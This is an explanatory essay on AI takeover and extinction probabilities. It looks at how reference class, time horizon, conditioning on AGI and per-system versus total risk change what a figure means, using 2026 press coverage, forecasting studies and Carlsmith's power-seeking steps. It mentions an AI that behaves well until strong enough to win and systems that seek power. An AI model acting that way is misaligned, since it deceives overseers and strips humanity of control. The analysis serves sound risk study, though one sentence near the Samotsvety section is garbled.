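# What a stated probability of AI takeover means: reference class, time horizon, and risk per system or in total

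## What does "a 10% chance of AI takeover" leave unsaid?

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems gain control over what happens on Earth and humans can no longer stop them. This has never happened. Many people who build or study AI still give a probability for it, or for the related event of AI killing everyone, mostly as a bare percentage. Two people who both say "10%" may mean different events or time periods, or assume different things about what humans do in the meantime. They can disagree without noticing, and people with very different numbers can agree. An exchange between AI researchers in September 2026, reported by newspapers around the world, is an example.

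On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. He explained his decision in a thread on X, writing that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no percentage, but Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend), gave one in reply. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) carried the reply in full. Hubinger said Coxon was correct and wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human in almost every field.

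In a second post, which appears in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026), Hubinger wrote that the risk from present models was low. He was worried instead about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. The Axios article also quotes a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who said AI could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly "in the next few years".

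These three people were publicly agreeing with one another, but their statements don't match. "The end of the decade" means the end of 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts decades, so Coxon was talking about the next three or four years. Hubinger's ten years run to September 2036. Marks widened the outcome to include things other than extinction. Coxon was reporting other people's beliefs, while Hubinger was giving his own. Hubinger's ">10%" also sets no upper limit, so someone whose private estimate is 11% or 60% could write it.

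### How the figure changed in the retelling

Many reporters got this right. Sky News, in a story that the radio station Gaydio republished, kept the "more than", the ten-year period and the remark about present models. The BBC also kept all three in the passage excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). It added that Hubinger had not spelled out how AI might wipe humans out.

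Other coverage confused the time periods. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post accurately but a few lines later restated it as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's date and name, though the article itself credits Hubinger and gives the right period. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, attributed Hubinger's longer period to Coxon. Novara Media's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'*, has quotation marks around a phrase that neither man wrote; it joins the first half of Coxon's sentence to something like the end of Hubinger's. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026)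 has both "within the decade" and "within the next decade" on the same page. Even the Axios reporters summarized all three researchers as warning about "this decade", directly above the full quotations.

Other coverage changed or left out the number, its conditions or the time period. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, Maxwell (2026) dropped the "more than" and opened with a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", a condition that appears in neither of Hubinger's posts. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) replaced the figure with a "non-zero chance" in the next decade. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* has no time period. By 11 September, when Reuters reported the reaction in the US Congress, the summary at the top of BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new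 AI rules* (2026) had no percentage or date, only extinction in the "not-too-distant future".

Several of these pages contain both the mistake and the correct quotation. Their writers seem to have treated "by the end of the decade", "within the next decade" and "by 2030" as equivalent. But any future in which AI has killed everyone by 2030 is also one in which it has done so by 2036, and the reverse isn't true. The chance by 2030 therefore can't exceed the chance by 2036, and it may be far smaller. Hubinger's post doesn't imply any particular figure for 2030.

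Coxon's post had more than 110 million views by the time Axios published its article on the subject. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes another gap, between what insiders mean by such numbers and how everyone else understands them. Inside a lab, a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside compare it with the risks they accept from an aeroplane or a drug, and by that standard it is extremely high. Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for an international treaty on AI, according to the Sky News text on Gaydio.

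### Takeover, extinction and existential catastrophe

Hubinger gave a probability of AI killing all humans, not of AI takeover. People often treat the two as interchangeable, and they overlap, but each can happen without the other.

A takeover can leave people alive, since AI systems might run the world and tolerate humans much as humans tolerate most animals. Someone can consistently believe that there is a 9% chance of a takeover and only a 1% chance that a takeover ends in extinction. AI could also help kill everyone without taking over. Scribner divides the feared paths into two, humans losing control of AI and humans using very powerful AI as a weapon. A pathogen that a group designed with AI's help would belong to the second.

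Existential catastrophe is a broader term that covers human extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but can never again decide anything important. The forum post *Disambiguating Doom* traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and distinguishes it from both extinction and "gigadeath", the death of billions. Gigadeath would be the worst event in history, but it would not count as existential if the survivors rebuilt. Another post, *Taboo P(doom)*, gives an example of what happens when speakers don't distinguish these outcomes. One person imagines AI taking humans apart for their atoms. Another imagines a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies and people may even live well, but humanity misses out on most of what the future could have held. They could give the same percentage but would probably want quite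 different responses.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are two terms for how capable the AI would have to be. AGI can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence is far more capable than that. People use different thresholds for AGI, so "once we have AGI" may refer to different years and different machines depending on the speaker. Hubinger was worried about superintelligence, so he could call the risk from present models low and still give a figure above 10% for the decade.

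### What kind of number it is

A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain can check herself against thousands of similar days. Nobody has a record of past AI takeovers to consult. The percentage therefore expresses a degree of belief: how strongly a person expects the event, given what she knows. A comparison makes this less vague. Someone who puts takeover at 10% finds it as likely as drawing the one black ball from an urn that holds ten. (Philosophers often explain degrees of belief through bets instead, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.)

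Degrees of belief are personal, but each person's must be consistent with each other. For example, a person can't consistently think human extinction is more likely than existential catastrophe, because human extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe.

Critics reply that a number with no data behind it is of little use. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who did much of the early work on neural networks and who puts his own estimate at 10–20%, told CNN that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling", as Scribner reports. Shendruk calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". They are right that nobody measured it, but readers need to know what a hunch is about before they can decide how far to trust it. It could be about 2030 or 2036, for example, and even a reader who wants to dismiss Hubinger's estimate needs to know what it covers.

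What the hunch is about depends heavily on what it assumes. An unconditional probability has every possibility weighed in, including that nobody ever builds AGI and that people act in time to prevent harm. A conditional probability takes something for granted and asks how likely the event is then. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company builds AGI within ten years, and a 20% chance that a takeover follows within those ten years if one does. Suppose she also thinks that without AGI no takeover can happen. Then, reading the upright bar as "given",

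P(takeover) = P(AGI) × P(takeover | AGI) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

She can honestly answer "20%" or "10%" when someone asks her about the risk of takeover. Both numbers describe the same opinion.

This is why Maxwell's added condition, "without proper safeguards", matters. Hubinger wrote no "if", so the natural reading of his post is that the overall risk is more than 10%, even allowing for the chance that somebody solves alignment or that governments step in. Maxwell's condition excludes those possibilities. Anyone who thinks safeguards help at all will put the risk without them higher than the overall risk, so applying Hubinger's overall figure to the case without safeguards makes him sound less worried than he is.

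Some speakers state their conditions. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board that same week, wrote that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if developers build it before alignment has become more robust, and that most people could die in that case. Axios printed this next to the unconditional percentages of Hubinger and others. Christiano's statement has two conditions, that superintelligence arrives and that alignment has not improved by then, so a reader needs a view on how likely each is to get an overall probability from it.

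### P(doom) and Isaac King's complaint

The informal name for all these numbers is P(doom), from the mathematical notation P(x) for the probability of x. The earliest known use appears to be a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, an internet forum whose members are very interested in probability and the dangers of AI. For years it was shorthand among its members and some AI researchers. It reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists, including Hinton, began to warn publicly about AI. That December, Shendruk recalls, the New York Times described it as a "morbid new statistic" that had caught on across Silicon Valley. Lists of well-known people and their P(doom)s followed, with values from about zero to above 99%.

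King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argued that people who worry about AI should drop the term "p(doom)", mainly because it can refer to many different questions. It can mean the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years. It can also mean the chance that we die shortly after AGI arrives, if it does, or the same chance for superintelligence. King estimated that there were about ten more readings, including the chance that AI kills everyone at any point in the indefinite future, and noted that some people extend the term to nuclear war and climate change.

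King's main concern was that this ambiguity leads to wasted argument, since people disagree about different things under each reading. Someone may believe that today's language models will never become AGI, but that real AGI will be very hard to control when it arrives. That person should give a low number for 2030 and a high one for 2100, and will look like an optimist or a pessimist depending on which date the interviewer had in mind. Very low numbers are just as hard to interpret. A person who puts the chance of AI killing everyone by 2032 at one in a million might doubt that AGI will exist by then. Or they might expect AGI but doubt that it could overpower humanity, or think that it could but would have no reason to kill people. An opponent needs to know which of these the person believes before they can argue against the estimate.

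King also mentioned a subtler ambiguity. A person may state the probability her own reasoning leads to, or the one she settles on after taking other people's views into account. In a 2024 question-and-answer session, for example, Hinton gave his independent impression as above 50% and his all-things-considered estimate as 10–20%. A journalist could accurately quote either as his P(doom).

Leaving out the time horizon matters less if AI passes quickly from human level to overwhelming power and the outcome is settled within a year or two of that point. In that case, the chance of takeover soon after AGI is nearly the same as the chance of takeover ever. Researchers assumed such a fast transition more often in the past than they do now. Even under that assumption, a probability that takes AGI as given differs from one that doesn't, and a probability for the next five years differs from one with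 no time limit if AGI might take thirty years.

King also thought the term was unpersuasive, because explicit probabilities strike most people as odd and the term had come to mark its users as members of a subculture. He advised describing the exact class of events to people who are comfortable with probability, and using ordinary language with everyone else. The reception of Hubinger's post suggests that ordinary language doesn't remove the problem. Hubinger didn't write "P(doom)" and named a definite outcome and period in plain English, but reporters still mixed up the period.

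### The blanks in the sentence

A full statement of the risk has to specify the outcome, the reference class, the conditions, the time period, and whether the risk is per system or in total. Hubinger's posts are more complete than most such statements, but they don't settle all five points.

His figure is clearly for extinction, so restating it as "a 10% chance of AI takeover" changes which outcome it describes. The chance of takeover could well be higher, since some takeovers would leave people alive.

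The reference class is the set of cases someone uses to estimate or judge a probability. For the risk of a flight, the obvious class is past flights. Hubinger named no class, though he made clear that he did not mean present models, and readers supplied their own. The Axios article, for instance, asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. That comparison uses a class with a long safety record, which superintelligence does not have.

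He stated no conditions, so the natural reading is that his estimate is unconditional, but he might have been assuming that companies would carry on roughly as they are.

The period needs a start date as well as an end date. "Within the next decade", written in September 2026, runs to September 2036. If someone repeats the figure in 2028 without its date, listeners will think it runs to 2038. A ten-year total also doesn't show how the risk is spread over those years, so nobody can work out a figure for 2030 from it.

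People most easily overlook whether the figure covers one system or all of them. Hubinger wrote about "AI" in general, which suggests he meant the total risk from every system anyone builds. But he works at Anthropic, so a reader could think he meant only Anthropic's models, or just the next one. Several companies each release several models a year, so a 10% risk from a single model would be a far more alarming claim than a 10% risk from all of them together.

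A complete version of the claim might be: "There is a 10% chance that at least one AI system, from any developer, takes control from humanity between September 2026 and September 2036. This estimate allows for whatever companies and governments do to prevent it. It is based on arguments about how superintelligence would behave, since there are no past cases to count."

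## What is the percentage a percentage of?

A percentage usually describes a share of something, such as 10% of voters or 10% of the eggs in a box. When people give a percentage for a one-off event, they don't say what it is a share of, so listeners may assume something the speaker didn't mean.

*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig et al., 2005) describes a psychiatrist who used to tell patients starting the antidepressant Prozac that they had a 30–50% risk of sexual problems such as impotence. Many became anxious. He then began telling them that three to five of every ten people he prescribed it to had such problems, which seemed to put patients more at ease. He realized he had never asked how patients understood the percentage. Many had thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters, because they took the reference class to be those encounters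 rather than his patients.

### Thirty per cent of what, when it rains

Rain forecasts are a good test because they have a standard meaning. When meteorologists give a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, they mean that at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three out of ten cases when conditions are like today's. In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer's team paid 750 people in public places in five cities to say how they understood such a forecast. The cities differed in how much the public had been exposed to these percentages. New York's media had used them since 1965, Amsterdam's since 1975 and Berlin's since the late 1980s. In Milan only websites gave them, and in Athens the mass media didn't use them at all.

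Each person picked the most and the least appropriate of three readings of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow: that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose days, which is what meteorologists mean. In the four European cities, only between a fifth and a third did. People there most often picked time as the most appropriate reading and days as the least, and one person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd".

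People gave more varied interpretations when they explained the forecast in their own words. Several thought it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin said that if you see 100 clouds, 30 of them are black. A young woman in Athens came close to the official meaning when she said that if we had 100 lives, it would rain tomorrow in 30 of them.

People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the days reading (a correlation of 0.2), and New York was the only city that fitted the idea that longer exposure brings better understanding. An earlier study of 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly students, found that just 3% chose the time reading and 3% the area reading, but its answer options were longer and more careful. The size of the confusion therefore depends partly on how researchers ask. But in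 the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Joslyn reports that many people still take a 20% chance of rain to mean a fifth of the area or a fifth of the day.

Misreading the percentage makes little difference to when people take an umbrella. Those who read it as a share of days would take one at a 56% chance of rain on average, those who read it as a share of time at 54%, and those who read it as a share of the region at 51%. But the wrong readings do change the meaning of the forecast. If it rains for 30% of the day, rain is certain and only the timing is in doubt, whereas on the meteorologists' reading it may not rain at all. Someone could similarly misread a 10% chance of AI killing everyone as AI killing a tenth of humanity, or as a tenth of researchers expecting AI to kill everyone.

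Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend that forecasters always state the reference class. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain, for example, could add that it rains in three out of ten cases when they make this prediction. No one can give a similar explanation for a probability of AI takeover, because there are no earlier cases to count.

### One event, many classes

Having plenty of past cases wouldn't settle the probability either. Suppose a fifty-year-old man smokes and runs marathons, and 5% of men his age die within ten years, but 12% of the smokers and 2% of the marathon runners do. He belongs to all three groups, so his chance of dying in that time could be 5%, 12% or 2%. Counting only smokers who run marathons seems better, but there may be very few of them, and if we keep adding facts about him, he will eventually be the only person in the group.

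Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek writes that it arises whenever we can classify an event in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. Many philosophers had considered it fatal to frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens in a class. Hájek argues that the other main theories face versions of it too, including subjectivism, the view that a probability is a degree of belief.

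People usually defend a percentage for AI takeover as "only a degree of belief", but this avoids the reference class problem only if any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable. Hájek objects that probabilities of this kind give us no reason to let them guide what we do. Someone who says that beliefs must also fit the evidence has to decide which evidence counts, and that means choosing between the smokers and the runners. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan 2023) makes the same point about medicine. A doctor who calls a patient's risk a degree of belief still has to decide which objective facts should constrain that belief.

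Hájek's partial solution is to treat conditional probability as the basic notion. The man would then have no unconditional chance of dying, only a chance given that he smokes and another given that he runs, and the two don't conflict. Hájek admits that this doesn't solve the practical problem, since the man still needs to know which one to act on.

Weather services and insurers can tolerate the reference class problem because they make so many predictions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) is a philosophy paper about predicting many individual cases at once. Statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem in that situation, but they can't solve it for a single case, such as an AI takeover.

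### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff looked for reference classes that could give him a prior, a starting probability to adjust for whatever is special about the case. Good forecasters often begin this way, but he knew of nobody who had tried it for superhuman AGI. He collected six groups of events that the arrival of superhuman AGI might belong to and estimated how often the events in each group had ended badly.

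He looked at two outcomes. One was human extinction. The other, which he called takeover, was the share of the resources otherwise available to humans that AI would come to control. The second percentage is therefore mostly a percentage of resources, and a figure of 20% doesn't mean a 20% chance that humans lose control for good. He noted that takeover in his sense could even increase humanity's potential. His main results for a fifty-year period were:

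| Reference class | Chance of extinction: average (range) | Share of resources AI controls: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | 6.7% (0–67%) | 6.0% (near 0–50%) |
| Other suggested extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% (0–0.056%) | not estimated |
| Governments and corporations | not estimated | 20% (4.7–50%) |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% (0.6–6.3%) | 13.7% (1.3–17.8%) |
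| AI systems so far | 0.07% (0–0.10%) | 30.5% (34.3–69.3%) |
| Defective products | 2.3% (near 0–58.5%) | not estimated |

Some entries are proxies for what their column is meant to measure. For earlier inventions, the right-hand column gives the chance that a major invention transforms the world, which Freitas-Groff admits is quite different from a share of resources. For products, the extinction column gives the rate of serious defects, which ranges from the chance of dying from recalled meat, about two in ten billion, to the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years. The row for existing AI systems also contains a mistake, because its average is lower than the lowest number in its range.

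He gave the most weight to newly intelligent species. People who worry about AI often compare humanity's future position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends on us. About half of all species of megafauna, or very large animals, died out shortly after humans arrived, which suggests a figure of 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and he knew of no other that had driven anything to extinction, so the average for a great ape is 50% ÷ 8 = 6.25%. There are about 450 species of primate, so the average for a primate is about 0.11%. All three figures come from the same extinctions and differ only in whether AGI is compared to a human, a great ape or a primate.

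A forecaster can also narrow the reference class. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, they wiped out 62–80% of megafauna, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. Someone who expects AI capabilities to jump suddenly could reasonably prefer the 62–80% figures.

Earlier inventions required a different method, since none has caused human extinction and a plain count would give zero. Freitas-Groff began by assuming almost no knowledge of the true rate, using a standard starting distribution whose average is 50%, and then updated it on the inventions humanity has survived. After n dangerous inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is

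0.5 / (n + 1) = 1 / (2n + 2).

He counted ten broad categories of invention that might have looked threatening and that had been around for at least ten years, which gives 1/22, or about 4.5%. Counting about ninety single inventions instead gives 0.5%, so the result depends on whether, say, two related weapons are one invention or two. He also asked how high the true rate could be if surviving this long had been a one-in-a-hundred stroke of luck. For ten categories it is 37%, because 0.63 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.01, so surviving ten is weak evidence that the eleventh is safe.

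### Risk per year and risk per event

A class can also give a risk per year or a risk per event, and these are easy to confuse. Biological attacks in wartime show the difference. Freitas-Groff estimated a 0.0087% chance that one such attack kills everyone. He counted six attacks in two hundred years, so the yearly risk is

0.0087% × 6/200 ≈ 0.00026%.

The yearly figure is lower because most years have no attack. For the whole class of suggested extinction threats, his average was 0.12% per event but 0.005% over fifty years.

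The yearly risk is the right figure to compare with AGI if AGI is like living on a planet that asteroids sometimes hit, which philosophers call a state risk. If AGI is more like an asteroid already on its way, a transition risk, we need the risk per event. Freitas-Groff thought the per-event figure more suitable the more the danger comes early in AGI's existence. Averaged over all his reference classes, the chance of extinction was 1.0% in the first ten years, 3.75% in the first fifty, and 5.0% with no time limit.

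These periods mostly begin when superhuman AI arrives, but his summary gives the fifty-year figures as the chance of extinction "by 2070", which would be the same period only if superhuman AI had arrived around 2020. The ten-year figures also depend on how fast AI acts. He gave half the weight to the possibility that it acts at the speed of a biological species, in which case the human comparison implies roughly no extinctions in the first decade. He gave the other half to a much faster pace based on the amount of computation.

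Overall, he put the prior for extinction between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. His numbers average 4% using the ordinary mean and 0.03% using the geometric mean, which very small values pull down much further. He put AI's share of resources at 5–60%. He called the exercise rough and non-academic and asked people to adjust his numbers rather than treat them as final.

A critic could call this "reference class tennis", in which each side picks whichever class suits it. Freitas-Groff accepted that there are many classes to choose from but thought the exercise was still informative. An extinction risk in the single digits or low double digits, in percent, fits his classes. The only one that supports a much higher estimate by itself is what humans did to megafauna. Higher estimates could still be right, since AGI may be more like the arrival of humans than like a faulty car, but someone with a high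 estimate has to defend that comparison.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject all of these classes. They accept that no forecast has a perfect reference class and that some classes are just closer than others. An insurer's estimate of accident risk might change by 20% with a different set of past drivers, which is good enough for selling insurance. Greece leaving the euro would have been unprecedented, but forecasters could compare it with other countries withdrawing from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor consider animal extinctions and the industrial revolution much less similar to the event being forecast. They think we can learn nothing from these about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster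 needs to know.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has caused human extinction, but astronomers have data on thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. They can then use physics to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it.

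Freitas-Groff's own attempt supports them on this point. He tried to extrapolate from deaths in reported AI incidents to an incident that kills eight billion people, but he had at most a few dozen fatal incidents to work from. None of the curves he tried passed a test of fit. Some implied a yearly risk of zero and others a risk of about 1 in 10,000, so the answer depended on which curve he chose.

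That leaves personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers" as Narayanan and Kapoor put it. They argue that a forecaster's record on other questions is little evidence of how well she estimates small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another is just as good except that she never goes below 1%. They differ only on events with a true probability under 1%, which make up about 1% of all events if the true probabilities are spread evenly. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a common way of grading forecasts, the second forecaster's expected score on those events is only about 0.01 worse. Averaged over all events, the gap is around 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. This is so small compared with the variation due to luck that we would need on the order of 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million, forecasts to be confident which forecaster is better.

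This argument is strongest for disputes between 1% and one in a million. For a forecaster who never goes below 10%, the same formula gives about ten thousand forecasts, a large but not absurd number. The bigger obstacle at that level is that success in predicting elections may not carry over to predicting what superintelligence will do.

Their conclusion applies only to governments. They don't mind companies or researchers using such forecasts, and they largely agree that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. But they argue that a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they could accept, and that a number the forecaster can't explain doesn't provide one.

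Critics made similar complaints after Hubinger's post in September 2026. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, compared the post with the pandemic, when epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology. He wrote that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from a head of alignment research assume it has a similar basis. Gold accepts that probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but he thinks insiders should warn the public without giving probabilities. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked what a sensible estimate would look like. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them name a measurable event and a deadline, then waiting for the result, but this method is little help when the event is the death of everyone.

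Harford mentions one way to get some evidence. Tetlock is involved in a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters of many sizes, starting at the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. We can observe the smaller disasters, and we may learn something from them about the larger ones. This resembles the asteroid method, but without the physics. It would probably work better for accidents that can grow gradually than for a takeover by an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to win.

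### What a degree of belief can do without past cases

The standard reply to the critics is that a subjective probability is not meant to be a share of past takeovers. Even rain forecasts have been defined subjectively. Gigerenzer and colleagues quote the forecasting researchers Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, who said that a forecaster gives a probability of 3/10 if she would be equally happy with three dollars for certain or ten dollars if it rains. Murphy and Winkler stressed that this was about one unique situation and not "a large collection of similar situations". On that definition, a 10% probability of takeover means that the speaker values a ticket that pays out on takeover at 10% of the prize, assuming the prize could be collected.

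This is enough to show that the number means something. Judgements like it also seem hard to avoid. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger exaggerated, says any guess is a wild one, but according to Scribner he also considers AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That compares two probabilities, and there is no frequency for either. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that governments don't worry much about alien invasion. Governments are surely right not to, even though there is no reference class of planets that would prove the risk is low.

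*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stating numbers makes people accountable, since we can check who keeps being right about AI progress. We can check that, but a good record on progress makes someone's takeover forecast more credible only if people who predict new capabilities well are also good at predicting what the systems will do with them, and nobody has shown that.

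But a meaningful number can still be unreliable. Under Murphy and Winkler's definition, a 30% forecast expresses how likely the forecaster thinks rain is tomorrow, and we listen to her because it has rained on about 30% of the days when she said 30%. A researcher who gives takeover 10% has no such record. We learn what he believes, and his belief is some evidence because he works on the subject. Whether we should believe it too depends on his reasons, so Hájek and the critics are right on this point.

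The critics go too far if they treat the lack of a good estimate as a reason to think the risk is small. If nobody can justify 10%, nobody can justify 0.01% either. One of the first comments under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the same uncertainty applies to their own claim that restricting AI development is likely to make existential risk worse. They answer the general worry by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it isn't a finding about forecasts. Someone who places the burden on companies building a possibly lethal technology could accept their whole argument about reference classes and still support the opposite policy.

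Asking a speaker which past cases, if any, influenced the number is still useful, because the answer shows what ought to change it. Someone who bases a 10% estimate on what humans did to large animals should lower it if developers learn to choose an AI's goals reliably, since those animals could not choose what humans wanted. Someone who bases it on a short list of dangerous inventions that humanity survived should lower it a little each time another one turns out to be harmless.

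## Does the figure assume that AGI is built, and that nobody acts to prevent harm?

The chance of an AI takeover depends on whether anyone builds an AI capable of one, and on what people do to prevent it. Some speakers account for both uncertainties in their figure. Others assume that such an AI is built, or that nobody acts to prevent a takeover, often without saying so. Their figure can then be several times higher than it would be if they accounted for both.

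### Futures with and without AGI

Suppose a forecaster wants the chance of takeover by 2050. She can sort all possible futures into those in which someone builds AGI by 2050 and those in which nobody does. Her total is the average of the risks in the two groups, weighted by how likely she thinks each group is. This is the law of total probability:

P(takeover) = P(AGI) × P(takeover | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(takeover | no AGI),

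where every event has the same deadline, 2050.

People often leave out the second product because they assume that only AGI could take over. Whether that assumption is safe depends on how strictly they define AGI. An AI that beat every human at hacking and persuasion but failed at much ordinary office work might be able to take over without counting as AGI. A stricter definition moves some of the risk from the first product to the second without changing the total.

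The second product can be large for other kinds of harm. In notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) published, one forecaster estimated the chance that AI causes a million deaths, including deaths in wars fought with AI. The forecaster put the probability of superintelligence within ten years at about 0.4, and the probability of a million deaths at about 0.7 with superintelligence and 0.2 without it. The total is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40, so 30% of the risk comes from futures without superintelligence.

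Suppose Ana and Boris agree that takeover by 2050 has a 30% chance if someone builds AGI by then and no chance otherwise. Ana thinks AGI by 2050 is 90% likely, and Boris thinks it is 10% likely. Her total probability of takeover is 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%, and his is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. An interviewer who hears only the totals will take Ana for a pessimist about controlling AI and Boris for an optimist, although they disagree only about how likely AGI is by 2050.

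Equal totals can be just as misleading. Suppose Clara and Dev both put the probability of AI takeover at 9%. Clara thinks AGI is 90% likely to be built and would then lead to takeover with 10% probability, while Dev thinks AGI is 10% likely and would then lead to takeover with 90% probability. If a company unveiled a convincing AGI next year, Clara's figure would rise to about 10% and Dev's to about 90%.

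### Dividing 25 by 38

Comparing a conditional figure with a total leads to mistakes. Eleven members of Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38% if someone develops AGI by 2070 (Samotsvety, September 2022). The 38% covers every kind of AI catastrophe, including takeover.

The newsletter Future Matters reported both numbers and added that takeover was therefore about two-thirds of the overall AI risk, since 25/38 ≈ 0.66. Eli Lifland, who had written up the forecasts, pointed out in a comment that the 38% assumed AGI and the 25% didn't. The group had also put the chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2100 at 81%. He used this to turn the 25% into a conditional figure:

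0.25 / 0.81 ≈ 31%, and 0.31 / 0.38 ≈ 82%.

The editors corrected the text to "roughly four fifths". One of the editors belonged to Samotsvety, so even someone close to the forecasts had missed the mismatch.

Lifland's correction removes the main error, but the dates still don't match. The 38% is for AGI that arrives by 2070, and it sets no deadline for the catastrophe. The 25% and the 81% both run to 2100. The milestones differ too. For AGI by 2100 the group gave 73%, and with that number the takeover share becomes 0.25 / 0.73 / 0.38 ≈ 90%. (The 25% and the 81% also set aside futures in which some other catastrophe comes first, which the AGI figures don't.)

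Matching the dates would take a probability for AGI by 2070, which the group didn't publish. It should lie between their 32% for the next 20 years and their 73% for 2100. Suppose it is 60%, which leaves 13% for AGI arriving between 2070 and 2100. Suppose also that AGI arriving that late is only half as likely to take over by 2100, because it has less time. If x is the chance of takeover by 2100 given AGI by 2070, then

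0.25 = 0.60x + 0.13 × x/2,

which makes x about 38%. Takeover would then be almost all of the group's AI risk.

I wouldn't be the only possible reading of these numbers, though, because each one is a kind of average over people who disagreed enormously.

Different assumptions about 2070 would give a different share. Individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5% for takeover and from 4% to 98% for catastrophe given AGI. The five members who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism before joining gave 14%, 86% and 23%, compared with 25%, 81% and 38% for the whole group. Lifland's method puts the five members' takeover share at about 71%.

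It is safe to divide one risk estimate by another when both assume the same condition. The contest essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* assumes AGI by 2070 throughout. It estimates the risk of existential catastrophe at about 6% from losing control of AGI and about 12% from all AGI-related causes, so loss of control accounts for about half of the total.

### Carlsmith's six steps

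A forecaster can also split the path to takeover into many steps. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what gaining power would do for them. He gave each step a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

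| By 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
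| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

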